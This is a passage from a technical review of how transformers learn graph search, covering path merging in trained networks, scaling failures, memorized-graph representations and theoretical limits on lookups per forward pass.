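P is the path from the start to the goal, the S<sub>i</sub> are the other paths from the start that share only the start vertex with P, and the bars denote length in edges. In the example tree, P has seven edges and the only alternative, R→X→Y→Z, has three, so the lookahead is 3.

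Lookahead is the distance a solver has to search to be sure of the first step, either by finding the goal or by ruling out every alternative. Saparov and colleagues describe it as the number of steps the model must search to find the goal, which doesn't quite match the formula. Three steps down the true path lead only to C, four edges short of G, but three steps are enough to choose A by elimination. The formula takes the longest alternative because a solver has to rule out all of them. If Z→G replaces F→G, the path to the goal has four edges and the dead end has six, so the lookahead is 4 and finding the goal takes fewer steps than elimination.

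Path merging has no obvious way to benefit from elimination. After layer 2, neither A's set nor X's contains G, so the network could choose A at that point only if it also detected that X's set had stopped growing. Otherwise it needs the fourth layer, as it would for a tree with a much longer dead end. This matters little for the graphs in the study, because the generator starts with a goal path of L edges and makes the competing branches L or L + 1 edges long. In the star graphs of Xu and colleagues, the lookahead is the length of a branch.

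### The trained networks

The graphs in the study are directed and acyclic (they have one-way edges and no loops), but they aren't limited to trees. The prompt lists the edges in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and the network has to output only the next vertex on a path to the goal. In testing, the next vertex on any such path counts as correct.

The main networks had six layers, one attention head per layer and a hidden size of 16. They had no *causal mask*, the usual restriction of attention to earlier positions, so information from any edge in the list could reach any other. The graphs had up to 41 vertices.

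Each network trained on 883 million examples. The program generated new examples throughout training and removed any that were also in the test set, so memorizing them could not help on the test. One network trained on "balanced" graphs, which Saparov and colleagues designed to block simple shortcuts and cover lookaheads from 1 to 20 evenly. On new graphs, this network answered correctly at least 96% of the time at every lookahead.

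### Rebuilding the computation from attention weights

To find out how the networks did this, the researchers developed a method that reconstructs the computation for one input at a time. It has five steps:

1. They run the network on a graph and record its activations, its attention weights and the logit of its answer.
2. In the last layer, they set each attention weight of the final position to zero, one at a time, and mark it as important if the logit falls by more than a threshold. They also try raising each weight to the largest value in its row. Some heads attend strongly to every position except one, and in that case the low weight carries the information.
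3. They change the weights in the earlier layers in the same two ways. A weight is important if changing it lowers the logit of the answer or noticeably alters an important weight in the last layer.
4. For each important weight, they look for the parts of the prompt it depends on. They replace a vertex name with one that doesn't occur in the graph, or blank out the code for a position, and check whether the match between query and key changes.
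5. They then work upward from the input, where each position holds only its own name and place. If an attention operation depends only on information that earlier operations have already brought to the two positions, it counts as explained, and the receiving position now holds the information from both. Finally, they discard the operations that don't lead to the output.

Step 4 is a form of activation patching. In the table above, A's position attends to C's in layer 3 because C belongs to both sets. If the researchers rename C and recompute only the query at A's position, that query should match the key at C's position less well.

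The first five steps of the analysis don't assume a particular algorithm, but the last step does. Saparov and colleagues sorted the operations into merges of reachable sets and copies from vertices reachable from the start or the goal, and discarded the rest. They counted an input as explained by path merging if, for every vertex on the path to the goal, an unbroken series of merges led from that vertex's position in the first layer to the final position in the last layer.

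The analysis covered 2,000 inputs, with 100 for each lookahead from 1 to 19 and another 100 from ordinary random graphs. For the network trained on all lookaheads, path merging explained between 92% and 99% of the inputs in each group. In an untrained network, used as a control, the method found path merging in 5% of the random graphs, 5% of the graphs with lookahead 1, and none of the others, so it doesn't simply find merges in any network.

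An analysis of 100 graphs with lookahead 9 gives more direct evidence of doubling. In the first and second layers of this network, vertices on the path mostly copied from the vertex one edge closer to the start. In the third layer they copied from two edges away, and in the fourth from four. These distances match the table, where A copies from B, B, C and E, but this network worked backward from the goal.

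A second network, trained only on lookaheads up to 12, showed a less regular pattern. Layers 1 and 4 seemed to work backward, and layers 2 and 3 forward. The researchers suggest that the direction depends on a network's random starting weights, but the two networks also had different training data, so comparing them can't show whether this is true.

### Merges that fall short

The second network shows where the learned algorithm fails. A merge is *maximal* if it joins the largest sets available at that layer, but many merges in both networks were not maximal.

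| Lookahead | Correct answers | Inputs explained | Maximal merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 99% | 74% |
| 13 | 99% | 100% | 77% |
| 14 | 96% | 97% | 78% |
| 15 | 84% | 95% | 79% |
| 16 | 67% | 92% | 79% |
| 17 | 53% | 87% | 80% |
| 19 | 50% | 84% | 78% |

The network did well at lookaheads 13 and 14, which it had never seen in training, but its accuracy fell quickly at longer ones. From 17 on it was right about half the time, which is about as good as guessing at random, because a graph of 41 vertices only has room for two separate branches of that length.

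Saparov and colleagues attribute this failure to the merges that aren't maximal. The network needs fewer than six layers for a lookahead of 12, so some merges can fall short without causing mistakes in training, and training then doesn't correct them. In the example tree, suppose C's position has collected D but not E before layer 3. A's set then ends at D after layer 3. In layer 4 it takes in D's set, which includes G, so the answer is still right. But A's set now extends only seven edges from A, instead of the eight that four layers of maximal merges would reach, so the network would miss a goal eight edges away.

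A network trained up to 12 can thus end up with a reach slightly above 12, instead of the 16 or 32 its layers allow. The exact reach can vary from graph to graph, which would also explain why accuracy declines over several steps.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. In the network trained on all lookaheads, between 14% and 31% of merges, depending on the group, also weren't maximal, yet it still solved the longest problems. In the second network, the share of maximal merges is about the same at lookahead 19 as at 13. So we can't predict where a network fails from the share alone. Presumably it matters which merges fall short, but the researchers didn't test this, for example by making those merges larger and checking whether accuracy recovered.

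The column of explained inputs is a bigger problem. At lookahead 19, the method found path merging in 84% of the inputs, although the network was practically guessing. The gap between explained inputs and correct answers is wider still for a network trained on ordinary random graphs, which rarely require a long search. At lookahead 5, path merging explained 88% of the inputs, but the network answered only 26% correctly. Evidently, merges can bring the final position information about every vertex on the path without leading the network to the right choice. The high scores are good evidence that the merges take place, but weaker evidence that they determine the answer. Saparov and colleagues allow that the networks may use other algorithms or heuristics at the same time.

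### Larger graphs and larger models

The researchers then tested whether path-finding gets easier or harder to learn with scale. In the first test, they kept the network fixed at eight layers and a hidden size of 16, and increased the maximum graph size from under 10 vertices to about 50. For each size, they trained networks from 14 random starting points, or *seeds*, on 236 million examples each. They counted a run as successful if it reached 99.5% accuracy on the training distribution. Successful runs became rarer as the graphs grew, and fewer than 20% of the seeds succeeded for graphs of more than 40 vertices.

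The networks had enough layers to run the algorithm, since eight layers of maximal merges would cover 128 edges, but they usually failed to learn it in training.

In the second test they fixed the graph size at 31 vertices and widened the networks from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters, with four seeds for each size. Training typically got stuck for a while at a mediocre solution before it found a good one. Larger networks reached the mediocre solution sooner, but their size made no clear difference to how long they took to get past it. The researchers saw the same difficulties in networks with a causal mask and the kind of position codes that current language models use. They also rewrote the edges as sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and larger graphs were again harder to learn. Letting a network write out its search step by step didn't remove the problem.

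Saparov and colleagues infer from these results that making transformers larger will not give them robust search abilities, and that future models will not solve the task with standard training. This is a strong conclusion to draw from networks of at most 60 million parameters, when large language models have thousands of times as many. They are more cautious at the end of the paper, where they say that search might still emerge at much larger sizes.

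The results also come from one training recipe, with a single optimizer and a fixed mix of problems. The amount of training seems to matter. The network that did well on graphs of up to 41 vertices had trained on 883 million examples, nearly four times as many as the networks in the scaling test. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more training.

### Later results

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, independently found similar scaling problems. Frydenlund's networks had a causal mask and two heads per layer, used a different optimizer, and learned from 100 million examples of star graphs. Several methods made the task learnable on small stars, but none kept working as the branches became longer or more numerous, and success again varied widely between seeds. Because the two setups have so little in common, the difficulty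 is less likely to come from a detail of Saparov and colleagues' training.

But Frydenlund draws a different conclusion from it, suspecting that the hard part is piecing the path together from a shuffled list of edges, rather than planning. In some of the failed runs, the network had already identified one end of a branch and only had to follow the edges to the other end, which involves no choice between branches. The vertex names in these graphs also mean nothing, whereas a model trained on ordinary text could use what it has learned about the things words refer to. Frydenlund warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for other kinds of search.

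Other work has changed the training or the architecture. Saparov and colleagues suggest training on easier problems first, or using *looped* transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) uses the second approach, training a single attention block on graph connectivity so that it can run for more loops on harder graphs. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) report that standard transformers learned an exact algorithm for connectivity once the training data contained only graphs within their capacity.

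*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025) reports that larger models do help in at least one related setting. The networks had to learn a single graph from training examples, each giving two vertices and whether a path connected them. On a grid of 100 vertices, wider networks generalized better, with accuracy on new pairs approaching 100%. A grid is easy because comparing two vertices' coordinates is enough to tell whether a path leads from one to the other. On a graph made of ten separate chains, which has no such simple coordinates, wider networks did no better.

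Accuracy rose with chain length. With ten chains, it was about 60% for 50 vertices in total, 80% for 100, and close to 100% for 200 or more. Longer chains had the opposite effect when the graph was in the prompt. Roy and Saparov's explanation is that a larger graph provides more connected pairs to learn from, and a network that learns only one graph can use all of them to work out where each vertex belongs.

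## Finding paths in graphs stored in the weights

Roy and Saparov's networks judged whether two vertices are connected. Finding a route through a memorized graph is harder because the network has to pick the right next node at every step. Researchers have proposed two accounts of how transformers do this: the weights hold either tables of edges and reachable targets, or something more like a map, where nodes on the same route lie close together.

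### Two learned tables

In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on paths through a single directed graph. Each training sequence lists the start node, the target node and then the whole path. For the example tree, the sequence for the path from C to G would be "C G C D E F G". In testing, the transformer gets a new pair of nodes and has to write a path between them.

With full knowledge of the graph, a simple rule solves this task:

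> next node = any k for which the edge i → k exists and k can reach t

Here i is the current node and t is the target. The rule needs one table of edges (the adjacency matrix) and another that lists which nodes can reach which targets (the reachability matrix). Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and one head can hold both tables, if its vectors have about as many dimensions as the graph has nodes. The head attends to the target and brings in the nodes that can reach it, while the MLP supplies the neighbors of the current node. The network then adds the two:

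> score of k = W<sub>edge</sub>(i, k) + W<sub>reach</sub>(t, k)

A node that is both a neighbor and on the way to the target gets the highest score.

That such weights exist doesn't mean that training finds them. For a simplified one-layer network, Wang and colleagues derived how training changes each weight. The slope of the loss with respect to W<sub>edge</sub>(i, k) is:

> total probability the network gives to k after i − number of times k follows i in the data

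Training moves a weight against its slope. If k never follows i, the slope is always positive, so the weight keeps falling. If k does follow i, the slope turns negative once the weight is low enough, and training pushes the weight back up. W<sub>reach</sub>(t, k) behaves the same way, depending on whether k ever appears as a next node on a path to t. The network therefore learns the edges in its training paths and what the researchers call *observed reachability*, but it doesn't combine these to infer that other nodes can also reach the target.

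### Two halves of a path

Suppose the training data contain these three paths through the example tree:

```
R → A → B → C
C → D → E → F → G
R → X → Y → Z
```

Together they cover every edge, and the first two form the path from R to G. But no training path runs all the way from R to G. If each weight were simply 1 for something seen in training and 0 otherwise, the scores at R with target G would be:

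| Candidate | Edge from R seen | Seen as a next node on a path to G | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and X | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D, E, F and G | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C, Y and Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six nodes tie for first place, but only A is correct, because X leads to the dead end and R has no edge to D, E, F or G. If the network picked A by chance, there would be a similar tie at the next step, between B and the same four nodes. The rule works from C onward because D is a neighbor of C and also occurs on a path to G.

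Learning that A leads to G would have made the network's training predictions worse. Whenever the target was G, the next node was D, E, F or G, so any probability the network gave to A increased the loss.

Even a training path from A to G would not help at R, because A would be the start of that path and the start doesn't count as a next node. In this tree, the only path that enters A on the way to G is the test path itself, which starts at R. In other directed graphs, several nodes may have edges to A, and a training path from any of them through A to G would be enough.

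### How accuracy falls

Wang and colleagues grouped test pairs by how much joining they require. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on random graphs of 100 nodes. They trained on 10% of the connected pairs, plus every edge as a one-step path, and tested on the rest.

| Nearest node seen on a training path to the target | Trained on the next node | Trained on the next two nodes |
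|---|---|---|
| The start itself | 93% | 95% |
| A neighbor of the start | 87% | 90% |
| A neighbor's neighbor | 64% | 73% |
| Only nodes farther along | 31% | 44% |

The rule covers the first two rows, and accuracy drops sharply in the third. Even 64% probably overstates the network's ability. A node in these graphs has about five outgoing edges on average, and several may lead to the target, so guessing a neighbor will often work.

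Wang and colleagues tried networks with up to six layers and six heads per layer, but pairs that required joining paths remained much harder in most cases. In their one-layer networks, nearly all the attention went to the target, as the theory assumes. Nodes that could reach a target but never did so in training had almost the same weights as nodes that couldn't reach it.

Another test used Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle about stacking blocks, represented as a graph of 73 states. Accuracy came close to 100%, but none of the test pairs required more joining than the rule can handle, so this result doesn't show whether the limit matters in practice.

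The last column in the table shows a partial remedy. Zhong and colleagues trained the network to predict two nodes at once, with an extra component that turned its next-node scores into scores for the node after that. Suppose a training path to G enters C from B, and another node Q also has an edge to C. When the network gives C too low a score as the second node, training can raise the scores of all nodes with edges to C, including Q. Q can then score higher as a step toward G, even though no training path went from Q to G. The version in the table also fed the true next node into the extra component during training.

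### Distances between edges

A network that could estimate the distance between any two nodes wouldn't need a reachability table. It could move to whichever neighbor of the current node is nearest the target. The transformer in *Spectral Journey* does something like this. Its graphs are in the prompt rather than memorized, but it shows how comparing distances can replace a climb.

The researchers trained two-layer networks on about a million shortest-path problems in undirected graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. They report 99.42% accuracy on new graphs. Single-layer networks failed to learn the task.

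After the first layer, the token that ends each edge in the prompt holds a vector for that edge. The researchers compared these vectors with the *line graph*, which has a node for each edge of the original graph and joins two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. They computed the eigenvectors of the line graph's normalized Laplacian, a matrix built from its connections. The eigenvectors with the smallest nonzero eigenvalues give each edge a few coordinates, which tend to be similar for edges in the same part of the graph. Distances between the network's vectors correlated strongly with distances between these coordinates (0.92 for the network with four heads).

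In the second layer, one head attends to edges that contain the current node and another to edges that contain the target. This suggested an algorithm, which the researchers call Spectral Line Navigation:

1. Take all edges at the current node and all edges at the target.
2. Measure the distance between each pair in the spectral coordinates.
3. Follow the edge at the current node that is closest to any edge at the target.

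If we ignore direction, the ten edges of the example tree form a single line from Y–Z to F–G. If an embedding kept them in this order, R–A would be nearer to F–G than R–X, so the comparison would pick A without visiting any node in between.

The algorithm, run without a neural network, found the shortest path in 99.32% of the tests. One coordinate per edge was enough for about 80% of the graphs. For the others, the researchers added more coordinates, apparently until the algorithm found the correct path. The score therefore shows that suitable coordinates usually exist, but not that any fixed number of them would work as well.

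The evidence that the network itself uses this algorithm is mostly correlational. The researchers did use it to make one correct prediction, that a network would need more dimensions than the graph has edges. On graphs with up to 45 edges, networks with 64 dimensions learned the task and those with 32 didn't. But other methods that store each edge separately might need just as many dimensions.

### A geometry of memorized nodes

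Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found similar distances in networks that had memorized a single large star graph. The networks learned every edge, in both directions, from examples with one node as the prompt and an adjacent node as the answer. They also trained on 75% of the full paths, with the leaf as the prompt and the path from root to leaf as the answer. The test used the remaining leaves.

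Only the first step from the root involves a choice. If the network stored the graph as a table of edges, it would have to follow up to ten edges back from the leaf to find that step. Training on the final answer alone doesn't reward following only some of those edges, so this should be very hard to learn. Yet the network succeeded even when the researchers trained it only on the first step of each path, with up to 100% accuracy on new leaves. (The paper gives the largest graph as 10,000 nodes in one place and 50,000 in another.) When the prompt lists the edges instead, networks trained the usual way fail on even small stars.

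The researchers explain this by distinguishing two kinds of memory. Writing Φ(u) for the vector of node u, the score for v as the next node is:

> associative memory: Φ(u)<sup>T</sup> W Φ(v)
>
> geometric memory: Φ(u) · Φ(v)

In associative memory, the vectors are arbitrary labels and the matrix W stores the graph's edges. In geometric memory, the vectors themselves encode the graph's structure, so nodes several steps apart can have similar vectors even if they never occurred together in training. If all the nodes on the branch from A to G have similar vectors, the network only has to find the child of R whose vector is most similar to G's.

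In the trained networks, each leaf's vector was closest to the vector of the first node on its branch. The pattern also appeared after training on edges alone, so it doesn't depend on practice at finding paths. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the vectors in their initial, arbitrary arrangement, the networks failed to learn the task. This is better evidence than the similarities alone that the networks use the learned arrangement, although freezing the vectors also limits how else the networks can learn.

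It is unclear why the geometry forms. The table was about as compact as the geometry, and on a tiny star, a wide network could learn the table in two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. In a simpler two-layer model, the vectors settled into the main eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, much like the coordinates in *Spectral Journey*. The transformer's arrangement was messier, and the researchers conjecture that it mixes the two kinds of memory.

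### Maps of mazes

Transformers trained on mazes seem to combine information stored in their weights with information from the prompt. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) found that a linear probe could reconstruct an entire maze from the residual stream at a single token, and that the learned token vectors had a spatial structure. The weights can store the layout of the grid because it recurs from maze to maze, but the open connections between cells change and come from the prompt.

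*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) studied networks trained on mazes of up to 7 × 7 cells. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features of which only a few are active at once, and found features that represent individual connections in the maze. According to the summary in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), these features are causal, meaning that changing them changes the network's behavior, and the networks could handle more active features than occurred in training. The features alone don't show how the networks find a route, which could be by climbing, merging reachable sets or comparing distances.

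### Where the accounts disagree

| Account | Contents of the weights | Computation at each step | New pairs it should solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tables | Seen edges, and nodes seen on the way to each target | Adds two lookups | Pairs where a neighbor of the start was seen on a path to the target |
| Node geometry | A vector for each node | Finds the neighbor most similar to the target | Any pair, if similarity reflects the route |
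| Edge distances | A method for placing the edges of a new graph | Finds the edge nearest to the target's edges | Pairs in new small graphs, with more errors where many paths are almost equally short |

The first two accounts conflict on the star graph. Its branches are separate, so a held-out path shares no edges with any training path. The two tables would not favor the correct branch, yet the network usually found it.

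Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that negative results like those of Wang and colleagues come from training only on paths, without separate examples of edges. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhong and colleagues included every edge as a one-step path and accuracy still fell to 64% and 31%. However, those one-step paths ran in only one direction, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that training on edges in both directions was critical on large stars. Their networks were also much larger than the one-layer networks in Zhong and colleagues' table.

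The theory behind the two tables covers only Wang and colleagues' simplified network, which gives every node a fixed vector at right angles to all the others, so no geometry can form. Their full transformers could move the vectors during training, but they also did badly on pairs that required joining.

The shape of the graph probably matters too. On a star, it's enough to know which branch a leaf belongs to. In a random directed graph, two nodes can be similar because both have edges to a third, even if neither can reach the other, so similarity alone is a poor guide to reachability. Roy and Saparov's wider networks did generalize to new pairs on a directed grid, where the nodes' coordinates determine whether one can reach the other. Training on the edges of Zhong and colleagues' random graphs in both directions would help separate the effect of the training data from that of the graph's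 shape.

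## How many steps fit in one forward pass

A lookup that uses the result of another has to happen in a later layer. The longest path a network can follow in one forward pass grows by one edge per layer if each lookup retrieves a single edge, but exponentially with the number of layers if each lookup retrieves a stretch of path that earlier layers have already put together.

The tree circuit of Brinkmann and colleagues looks up one edge at a time, so with *L* layers it reaches *L* − 1 edges. In their six-layer network, they measured five edges for the climb alone, without the registers, so five isn't a limit on what six layers can do.

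### Doubling the reach

Ma and Sojoudi work out how far a network can look ahead if it merges instead. They describe weights for a transformer that carries out depth-first search, writing down each node it visits. Before every move, it checks whether any unvisited child of the current node is close enough to the goal. With *k* layers, where *k* is at least 3, it can detect a goal up to this many edges from the current node:

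> 1 + 2<sup>*k* − 3</sup>

For six layers, this works as follows:

| Layer | What it does | Reach from each child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stores each edge in one place and copies the goal | 0 |
| 2 | Collects the neighbors of each node | 1 |
| 3 | Merges | 2 |
| 4 | Merges | 4 |
| 5 | Merges | 8 |
| 6 | Chooses the move | 8 |

The edge from the current node to the child brings the total to 9. At R in the example tree, A is six edges from G, so the six-layer version picks A. The five-layer version reaches only four edges past each child, so neither A nor X qualifies, and it picks whichever has the lower number, which may be X.

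This construction proves, without unproven assumptions, that suitable weights exist. It doesn't show that training would find them, or rule out that six layers could do better. Ma and Sojoudi's analysis of training covers only a two-layer version without look-ahead. Their construction has no causal mask, and its vectors get longer in proportion to the number of nodes. The check is a yes-or-no test, so if two children both lead to the goal within range, the network takes the first even when the other is closer.

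### Tripling it

Ye and colleagues study a different task, in which a network decides for every pair of nodes in an undirected graph whether a path connects them. They prove that a *disentangled transformer* with *L* layers can reach up to 3<sup>*L*</sup> edges away. In this simplified model, each layer appends its output to the vector at a position instead of adding it.

Each node has its own position, which starts with the node's row of the adjacency matrix *A*. This row has a 1 for each neighbor and a 1 for the node itself. An entry of the matrix power *A*<sup>*m*</sup> counts the walks of *m* steps between two nodes, where a step may stay in place. The entry is therefore positive exactly when the nodes are at most *m* edges apart, and a high enough power shows whether any two nodes are connected.

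With the simplest possible weights, attention computes this product, in which *h* stands for the vectors at all positions and *n* for the number of nodes:

> attention output = (1/*n*) · (*h* *h*<sup>T</sup>) *h*

Suppose *h* contains *A*<sup>*m*</sup>. The part in brackets, which determines where each position attends, then contains *A*<sup>*m*</sup> · *A*<sup>*m*</sup> = *A*<sup>2*m*</sup>. Multiplying by *h* once more gives *A*<sup>3*m*</sup>. The highest power is therefore 3 after the first layer, 9 after the second and 3<sup>*L*</sup> after *L* layers.

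If edges in the example tree run both ways, R's row and B's row both contain A, so R's position attends to B's and copies its row, which contains C, three edges from R. After this layer, R's row and F's row both contain C, so in the second layer R's position copies F's row, which contains G, seven edges from R. Each layer can triple the reach because sets that each reach *m* edges can overlap when their nodes are 2*m* edges apart, and the copied set extends another *m* edges.

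This trick requires two-way edges. In the original one-way tree, the rows of R and A both contain A, so A's position would also copy R's row, and X would seem reachable from A. A network can avoid this by comparing one node's set with another node's name, but then the reach only doubles.

Ye and colleagues also prove that no choice of nonnegative weights does better than 3<sup>*L*</sup>. If the network never links two unconnected nodes in any layer, the distance information travels can at most triple with each layer, so the network misses pairs that are 3<sup>*L*</sup> + 1 edges apart. If some layer does link two unconnected nodes, that mistake depends on only a limited number of nodes around each of the two. The researchers build a new graph that keeps these nodes and adds a separate chain of 3<sup>*L*</sup> + 1 edges. Later layers can't cancel the mistake because the weights are nonnegative,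 so the network also fails on this graph.

The result is exact and doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, but it doesn't cover negative weights, and the proof of the upper limit needs large graphs (1,703 nodes are enough for six layers). The vectors also double in length with every layer, and after six layers each position holds 128 numbers for every node in the graph.

Trained networks nevertheless had the predicted limit. Two-layer disentangled transformers trained on random 24-node graphs were at least 99% accurate on pairs of nodes up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer ones trained on random 64-node graphs were that accurate up to 27 edges. Both were unreliable beyond those distances, although training didn't force their weights to be nonnegative. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 edges.

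### Why 5, 9 and 729 aren't rivals

Six layers thus give a reach of 5, 9 or 729 edges, depending on the result. The formulas give these figures for other depths:

| Layers | Climbing one edge per layer | Look-ahead in depth-first search | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 27 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 81 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 729 |
| 12 | 11 | 513 | 531,441 |

Only the 5 in the climbing column is a measured value. With three or four layers, climbing reaches as far as the look-ahead construction, which uses its first two layers and its last for other work. The look-ahead construction's exponential growth lets it reach farther than climbing only when there are at least five layers.

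The connectivity figures are so much larger partly because that network starts with complete rows of the adjacency matrix, while the other two start with a list of edges and need at least one layer to assemble the rows. More importantly, determining whether two nodes are connected is easier than choosing which way to go. In the two-way version of the example tree, both A and X are connected to G, so a network that could determine connectivity over 729 edges still could not choose between them on that basis.

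The figures also differ in kind. One mechanism in one trained network reached 5, at least one set of weights can achieve 9, and no weights of a certain kind can achieve more than 729 on every graph. A six-layer network that finds 20-edge paths would be consistent with all three.

### Limits on composing functions

Other theoretical work is about which problems a transformer can't solve however well it is trained. The simplest case is composing two functions, such as finding a person's mother and then her profession. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) prove in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* that a single attention layer can't do this reliably if the functions are large enough.

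Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of *n* people, then the professions of *n* women, and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. A single attention layer has to gather information from the list of professions before it has identified John's mother. With *H* heads, *d* dimensions and *p* bits of precision, it can bring a summary of at most *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits to John's position. If there are also *n* possible professions, the full list takes *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. When the summary is shorter than that, two different lists must produce the same summary, so the layer will answer some question about one of them incorrectly.

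For one head with 128 dimensions and 32-bit numbers, this limit applies from *n* = 466. At *n* = 1,000, the layer must fail on at least 19% of random cases. The theorem needs no unproven assumption. Peng and colleagues also derive limits for transformers with any number of layers, but those depend on a conjecture about how much memory certain computations need.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, were the first to prove a limit for several layers without such a conjecture. Their task is a series of *L* lookups, each needing the result of the previous one. A small transformer with a causal mask can do this with *L* + 1 layers, but one with only *L* layers must be far larger, with a size that grows as a power of the prompt length. This matches the tree circuit, which also needs one more layer than the number of lookups.

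However, this theorem rules out only networks in which heads × dimensions × precision is at most *n*<sup>2<sup>−4*L*</sup></sup>, where *n* is the length of the prompt and *L* is the number of layers. For six layers and a million tokens, that limit is about 1.0000008, so the theorem excludes practically no network that anyone would build. It shows that depth and size trade off in principle, but it doesn't show where real models fail.

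### When lookups can be merged under a causal mask

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) seems to contradict this result. It proves that a transformer with a causal mask can do *k* lookups in a row with only ⌊log<sub>2</sub> *k*⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down, so six layers are enough for 16 lookups. Each lookup finds the last earlier occurrence of the current token and moves to the token that followed it, where the next lookup starts.

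The two results are compatible because the tasks differ in when the necessary information becomes available. In Sanford and colleagues' task, all the information needed at a position comes before it in the prompt. Each position can compute where one lookup leads, then use earlier positions' results to compute where two lead, then four, and so on.

In the task of Chen and colleagues, each lookup also needs a piece of the question, which comes at the end. The prompt is like a description of thousands of road junctions followed by a starting point and a list of exits to take. The positions that describe the junctions can't compute the route because they come before the list of exits. Only the last positions have access to both, and they have to compute the route one junction at a time. Without a causal mask, every position can use the question from the start, and the number of layers needed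 grows only with the logarithm of *L*.

The goal also comes at the end in the tree network, but the registers there avoid this problem because their chains don't depend on the goal.

### Logarithmic depth for connectivity

Sanford and colleagues also prove that a transformer can find the connected parts of a graph using a number of layers proportional to log *D*, where *D* is the largest distance between two nodes in the same part. The proof translates a known parallel algorithm into a transformer, with roughly one layer for each round of communication between computers. This proof doesn't rely on any unproven assumption.

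They also show that fewer layers aren't enough unless the network is very wide, but this result assumes the *one-versus-two-cycle conjecture*. According to the conjecture, computers that each hold only a small part of a graph need a number of rounds proportional to log *N* to tell a single ring of *N* nodes from two rings of *N*/2 nodes. If someone found a faster method, the lower limit on layers would no longer follow.

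A fixed-depth network will presumably fail on large enough graphs. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) explains why. Fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>, the class of fixed-depth circuits mentioned earlier. Connectivity in directed graphs is among the hardest problems in NL, a class that contains TC<sup>0</sup>. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve it for graphs of every size, the two classes would be equal, which theorists think unlikely but haven't ruled out. The argument doesn't apply to graphs up to a given size, since a network can have enough layers for those.

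### Looping and padding

A looped transformer can repeat its layers more often as the problem grows. This adds serial steps without generating tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal construct one that solves graph connectivity for any number of nodes *n*. Seventeen layers run once at the start, two layers repeat log<sub>2</sub> *n* times (rounded up), and one final layer computes the answer.

The prompt contains the adjacency matrix as *n*<sup>2</sup> tokens, followed by *n*<sup>3</sup> padding tokens. Each matrix token keeps track of whether a path leads from some node *i* to some node *j*. Each padding token stands for a route from *i* to *j* through a third node *k*. A loop has two steps:

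1. The padding token for (*i*, *k*, *j*) checks whether the network has already found paths from *i* to *k* and from *k* to *j*.
2. The matrix token for (*i*, *j*) checks whether this is true for any *k*. If so, it records a path from *i* to *j*.

Each loop doubles the length of the paths that the network can detect. The example tree has 11 nodes, so it would need 1,331 padding tokens and four loops, or 26 layers. A graph with twice as many nodes needs only one more loop. The repeated layers add to a residual stream that still contains their earlier output, so the construction has to erase old values before it can reuse the space.

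An ordinary transformer can use the same method without looping if it has enough layers. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers can handle graphs of up to 128 nodes, and 80 layers up to 2.1 billion. They call the second limit practically unbounded, but that is true only of depth. The padding for 128 nodes already takes about 2.1 million tokens, and the adjacency matrix for 2.1 billion nodes would have more than 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> entries. The construction is also a poor guide to small networks, because six layers would not complete its start-up phase.

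With padding but no loops, a fixed-depth network stays within TC<sup>0</sup>. Merrill and Sabharwal show that the network also stays within TC<sup>0</sup> if it writes out only a number of tokens proportional to log *n*. If TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than NL, as is usually assumed, then repeating layers log *n* times lets the network solve problems that it can't solve by writing log *n* tokens.

If another common conjecture is true, looping layers to a depth proportional to log *n* still isn't enough for some problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently, such as computing the output of an arbitrary logic circuit.

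### What training finds

Most of these theorems concern what a transformer can *express*, which isn't always what it learns in training. For example, the eight-layer networks of Saparov and colleagues usually failed to learn larger graphs that were well within their capacity. Ye and colleagues found that training data largely determines whether a network uses its capacity.

On some tasks, training comes close to the theory. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on their lookup task. Four-layer models did well on up to 4 consecutive lookups, five-layer models on up to 8, and six-layer models on up to 16, the most they tested. By their formula, four layers could manage 7 lookups and five could manage 15, so these results suggest that the networks don't use all of their depth, although a more detailed analysis in the same paper finds the same threshold that the formula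 gives. The attention patterns also resembled the theoretical construction, with heads attending to the positions that several lookups would lead to.

Merrill and Sabharwal tested depth against width on another task, in which the network has to keep track of the combined effect of a series of permutations (reorderings) of five items. They trained ordinary transformers, without loops, on 100 million sequences and recorded the longest series on which the best network of each size was at least 95% accurate. The results fit two simple formulas, where *n* is that length:

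> layers = 4.8 log<sub>2</sub> *n* − 15.8 (with a width of 512)
>
> *n* = 7.2 log<sub>2</sub>(width) − 41.7 (with 6 layers)

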